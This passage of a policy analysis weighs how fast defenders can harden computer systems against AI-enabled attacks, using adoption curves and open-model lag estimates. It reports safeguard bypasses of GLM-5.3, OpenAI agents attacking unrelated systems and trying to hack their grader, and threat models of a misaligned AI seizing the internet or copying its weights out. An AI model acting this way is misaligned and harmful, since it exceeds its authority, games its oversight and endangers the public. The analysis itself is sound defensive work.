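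AI also writes new code, and some of it is faulty. The software company JFrog blames AI coding assistants for a 3,110% rise in reported injection flaws, which let attackers slip commands into a program's input. A rise that large is hard to attribute to one cause. People were also searching harder for flaws, and a change in how they label them could have a large effect on the count. Sonatype found that 27.8% of the component versions GPT-5 recommended didn't exist, though such a mistake mostly wastes a developer's time, and newer models may make it less often.

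AI research can also create new tasks. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old type of cryptographic key. One gets around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking these keys in bulk. Systems that still use these keys became less secure that month without anyone changing them.

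A simple model shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose defenders fix a share f of vulnerable systems each year, and a share d of safe systems become vulnerable again. The two flows balance when:

vulnerable share = d / (d + f)

If f is 40% and d is 10%, the vulnerable share settles at 20%. If AI doubles the rate of fixing, it settles at about 11%. If AI doubles both rates, it stays at 20%, even though defenders do more work. These numbers are invented, but Tenable found that Log4Shell often came back, so d is not zero even for a single old flaw.

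### Which past case fits which kind of hardening?

Healey suggests a different precedent, the computer worms of around 2000, which spread by themselves through flaws that nearly all computers shared. SQL Slammer scanned more than 90% of the internet within ten minutes in January 2003. Healey expects AI to bring a similar period, and thinks AI defences will mainly help well-funded organisations and customers of the large platforms. But worms declined partly because of changes that users didn't have to make. Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months to retrain its programmers in security. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* also attributes much of the decline to firewalls, which block unwanted connections and can protect even unpatched computers. Firewalls became standard on PCs and at internet providers.

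The most useful reference class therefore depends on what the defenders have to do:

| Type of hardening | Closest past cases | Time they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Install a famous, urgent fix | Heartbleed, Log4Shell | Two months for about 90% of popular websites, ten months for 75% of company assets, over a decade for the last copies |
| Install an ordinary fix | Apache libraries, Healey's patching average | About four months for a fixed release, eight months for organisations to patch |
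| Change a setting through a control point | HTTPS, post-quantum key agreement | Two to seven years from 10% to 90% |
| Change a setting on each machine separately | SSLv3, exposed healthcare systems | From half in a year to almost no change |
| Repair or replace a component, with a deadline and a large budget | Year 2000 repair | About two years for the most important systems |
| Replace a component without them | IPv6, memory-safe languages | Two to three decades |

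AI is most likely to beat past times for ordinary fixes and for repairing or replacing components, because skilled labour is a large part of both. It can help less where the pace depends on one company's decision or on an owner who is absent.

A single problem can involve several rows of the table. To address the weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, a browser maker could reject the old keys with one update, and a company could issue longer keys to its own servers within weeks. But a machine with the old key built permanently into its hardware would keep it until somebody replaced the machine.

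## Can hardening finish before dangerous AI capability arrives?

Whether hardening can finish in time depends on how much hardening counts as finishing, and on whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from a misaligned AI pursuing its own goals.

Hardening every system is out of reach, since some websites still don't use HTTPS more than thirty years after it was introduced. A more realistic standard is to harden 90% of systems or, more narrowly, the most critical ones, such as power grids, water plants and the software that many of them share.

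How much hardening is enough depends on the attack. An attacker who wants to cause a power cut has to get into a particular utility, so hardening utilities helps directly. But an attacker who wants to build a botnet (a large group of hijacked machines under one controller) can use any weak devices. With an estimated 30 billion devices online, hardening 99% of them would still leave 300 million unhardened.

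### The adaptation buffer

A new AI ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and spreads later. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that nobody can keep a dangerous ability scarce for long. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Stopping criminals from ever getting AI that can hack a power grid would therefore take more and more intrusive controls. Toner prefers to lengthen the buffer between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, and to use that time well. Developers can extend the buffer by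 delaying wide release, and forecasters can start it earlier by predicting an ability before it appears.

The buffer usually ends with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and their developers cannot take them back. Several groups have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks for the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete and cites an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses tests of cyber skills, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported its result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives a rougher figure based on past trends.

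| What the estimate compares | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability, Epoch AI's average | September 2026 | about 4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
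| Past trends | June 2026 | about 8 months | Ee and Kraprayoon |

The cyber lag matters most for hardening, and it is longer than most of the others. All these lags also change daily. Raschka's leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. Companies may also have had equally good private models earlier, which would make the buffer longer for any defender allowed to use them.

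Open models' lag behind closed ones could shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because open models may be improving faster partly by learning from stronger closed models, which would help less as the gap closed.

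#### A buffer that has already ended

The buffer is over for one important ability, building sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could do this, and in August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and ranked it highest among open-weight models for cyber skills.

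Defenders with early access therefore had about four months. That was enough time to find thousands of flaws but not to fix most of them. Open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of those Anthropic had reported by November.

A published fix may still come too late to protect users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built an attack that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases. Hardening is therefore finished only when users have installed the fix, and a project that publishes fixes long before it ships them may leave its users less safe in the meantime.

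In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats this as the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that defenders have sped up their work out of public view, and that the strain on them is a sign that the system is working. But Lambert expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

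Each stronger ability will start a new buffer. Defenders will enter the next one with a backlog from the last.

### Why a misaligned AI may leave no buffer

Toner says that the argument for adaptation buffers does not cover AI takeover. The buffer is the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, and it protects people only because attackers have to wait for access. A misaligned AI doesn't have to wait, because it has the ability as soon as its developer has trained it, perhaps months before release, and it is already running on powerful computers. Limiting who can use the model therefore doesn't prevent a takeover by the model itself.

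Defenders could still prepare with the previous generation of models, if those models are good enough to harden systems and safe enough to trust. The time available is then the gap between two generations inside one company. Using the new model for hardening is riskier, because a misaligned AI could leave flaws in place or add new ones.

An incident in 2026 showed how such an attack might begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did little economic damage. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

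### How soon could it happen?

Amodei's warning is the most urgent. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a group of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He gave no probability, so this is a statement about what might become possible, not a prediction.

Other evidence points to rapid progress. The forecaster Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that automates coding was late 2029, but the AI Futures Project reports that he has since moved it earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping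 with the work.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expected more time. He noted that the length of task AI could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would handle tasks as long as a human career in the mid-2030s. Mozilla's newer figures give an earlier date. If task length starts at 12 hours in early 2026 and doubles every 5.5 months, it would reach 80,000 hours, roughly a career, around the end of 2031.

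This extrapolation assumes a steady trend and is based on tasks that the model completes only half the time. It is also a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous to computer systems, because models can already build attacks without being able to work independently for the length of a career. Under the forecasts, defenders have anywhere from a few months to several years.

### How much hardening fits into the time?

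Suppose a protective technology has reached 10% of systems, so the odds of adoption are 1 to 9. On the S-curve used earlier, each year multiplies those odds by e^g, where g is the growth rate of the log-odds. At the HTTPS rate of 0.67, one year multiplies them by 1.95, which brings adoption to about 18%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and for windows of six months (close to the cyber lag) and three years.

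| Growth at the rate of | g | After six months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 among Google's users since 2015 | 0.23 | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| HTTPS | 0.67 | 13% | 18% | 45% |
| The year 2000 repair | 2.0 | 23% | 45% | 98% |
| Post-quantum encryption in browsers | 2.4 | 27% | 55% | 99% |

No rate in the table is nearly fast enough to reach 90% adoption in one year. That would take a g of 4.4, nearly twice the post-quantum rate and more than six times the HTTPS rate. Reaching 90% in three years would take a g of about 1.5, which the two fastest cases exceeded. If AI doubled the HTTPS rate, adoption would reach 30% in one year and 86% in three.

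The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which favour defenders:

- **The rate stays constant.** Post-quantum encryption slowed after reaching half of traffic, to a g of about 0.9. With the same slowdown, three years would bring adoption to about 87% instead of 99%.
- **Adoption starts at 10%.** Many kinds of AI-driven hardening have barely begun. From 1%, three years at the HTTPS rate would reach only 7%. From 50%, they would reach 88%.
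- **Hardened systems stay hardened.** New flaws and newly installed old software would lower every figure.
- **Every system counts equally.** A power station and a forgotten photo website have the same weight.

The rates in the table also don't apply to every task, because they describe technologies that have to spread through a whole population of systems. Operators patched most popular websites against Heartbleed within two months, so a widely publicized fix can easily be deployed within a one-year window.

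### Will AI defences keep up?

Buterin mainly argues that forecasts of disaster often assume attackers will improve while defences stay the same. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes a superhuman AI that becomes powerful enough to kill everyone by 2030. Buterin objects that a world with such an AI would also have far better defences. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second strongest should be able to install protective equipment in buildings.

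Buterin expects defenders to have the long-run advantage in cybersecurity. Developers could run a highly capable bug-finder on every program before releasing it, or use AI to prove mathematically that the code does what it should. An attacker with a similar AI would then find little to exploit. Some flaws would remain because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want and companies would still tolerate mistakes in software that doesn't matter much. But Buterin thinks developers could secure the most critical systems, especially if they also learned to verify hardware.

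His evidence for this trend is thin. It includes a chart of falling bug rates that an AI tool compiled from published sources. His reasoning is stronger, since a program has a finite number of flaws and its developer can search for them first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) is more cautious. It reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI will help each side in some ways. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, but attackers choose when and where to strike and may need to succeed only once.

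Buterin also says the argument depends on who has access to strong models. If only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find many flaws. Buterin therefore worries about any one company or country getting far ahead, and sees some value in spreading AI widely. Spreading it widely conflicts with keeping strong models private to lengthen the buffer. The argument also doesn't resolve the case of a misaligned AI inside the leading developer, because for a time nobody else may have a model as good.

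The reasons to doubt that hardening will finish in time are mostly about people and money. Maintainers are already short of time, and they will have to read patches even more carefully if attackers use AI to submit helpful-looking changes with hidden flaws. Some weaknesses are in processors, where a software fix either slows the machine or doesn't exist. Everyone benefits from safer open-source software whether or not they help pay for it, so each company can wait for another to act.

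Under plausible assumptions, fixing most open-source flaws could cost anywhere from about $30 million to more than $150 billion. Waiting for AI to get cheaper would reduce the cost, but attackers would get the cheaper AI too. If open-weight models catch up in six or seven months, defenders have less than a year to raise the money, find the flaws and recruit people to fix them.

These two positions are compatible, because Buterin describes where security could end up and the pessimists describe how long it takes to get there. Buterin accepts that many of his proposed defences look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he replies that the scenario he criticises already assumes extraordinary speed. This argument works for software that AI can write, test and install by itself, but less well where contracts or planned shutdowns limit when updates can be installed.

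Anthropic combines both views in its May 2026 update on Glasswing. It expects models like Mythos to eventually make software far more secure by catching flaws before release, but warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. It also predicts that many companies will soon have equally capable models. Z.ai's release three months later confirmed the warning about the interim, but the long-term improvement in security is still a forecast.

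### Attempts to gain time

Anthropic gained time for defenders by giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to a quarantine, which helps only if people use the time to make and distribute a vaccine. They note that strict controls in China held Covid-19 back for two years, but many vulnerable people were still poorly protected when the controls ended. But limited release also delays the benefits of new models, prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

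Slowing AI development could leave more time to address both dangers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. One of their reasons was to allow time to develop security measures. The AI Futures Project went further that month, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

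*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a much smaller step on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

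Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figure comes from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

A different measure would gain more. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. Lifland calculated it for two earlier milestones:

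| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | about 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse.

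These delays would allow very little additional hardening. Starting from 10% adoption, three extra days at the HTTPS rate would add about 0.05 percentage points, and 126 days would add 2.3 points. A delay to 2040 would allow thirteen years, which would be ample at the HTTPS rate, but at the IPv6 rate adoption would reach only about 69%.

This measure alone is an unfair test of Anthropic's delay. Better protection of the weights could prevent a theft that would suddenly end the buffer, and better alignment would reduce the rest of the world's need to harden against the model. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland disagrees, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years and probably an agreement with China.

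Outsiders also need a way to check that a slowdown is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. After an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies is meant to provide such checks.

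### Securing critical systems first

If there isn't time to harden everything, hardening the most critical systems first prevents more harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems account for 60% of the harm attackers could do, and defenders have already hardened 10% of those 50 and 10% of the rest. One year at the HTTPS rate adds 78 hardened systems. Spreading these evenly would raise the share of potential harm protected against from 10% to about 18%, while starting with the critical systems would raise it to about 65%.

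These numbers are invented, and real critical systems are often harder to change. If each critical system took five times as much work as an ordinary one, a year of the same effort would protect against about 29% of the harm, which is still better than spreading the effort evenly.

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to choose what to harden first. One is to start with companies that serve many customers, such as cloud providers, because improving their tools protects many organisations at once. This approach relies on control points, which produced the fastest growth in past rollouts. The other is to start where a failure would hurt people most. They put energy, water, transport and communications first among civilian systems, and the systems that control nuclear weapons first among military ones. They would also prioritise open-source software that many sectors share and security devices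 at the edge of company networks. The security firm Mandiant found that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in such devices.

The official US definition of critical infrastructure is too broad for this purpose, since it covers sixteen sectors and includes shopping malls. Lohn notes that state and local bodies run much of this infrastructure, and that the number and variety of systems make it hard to defend them all well.

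Many hospitals, ports and water companies also lack the staff to use a powerful AI model, even if a developer gives them access. They have often relied on being too obscure to interest skilled attackers, and cheap AI attacks could end that protection. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to pay for finished tools and for engineers to install them on site. A US programme is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching for hospitals, and one of its teams is building digital copies of hospital systems so that updates can be tested safely.

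The list should also include the AI developer's own network, since an attack by a misaligned AI would probably start there. Hardening that network could keep the AI from reaching the internet or copying its weights elsewhere. This is a much smaller job than securing millions of routers because only a handful of companies would have to act, and those companies employ some of the world's best engineers.

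Planners should also consider how long a service would take to restore. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that a well-protected power grid may recover within hours, while a damaged water plant or railway could take days. A water company that cannot replace its old control system this year may still be able to train staff to run the pumps by hand.
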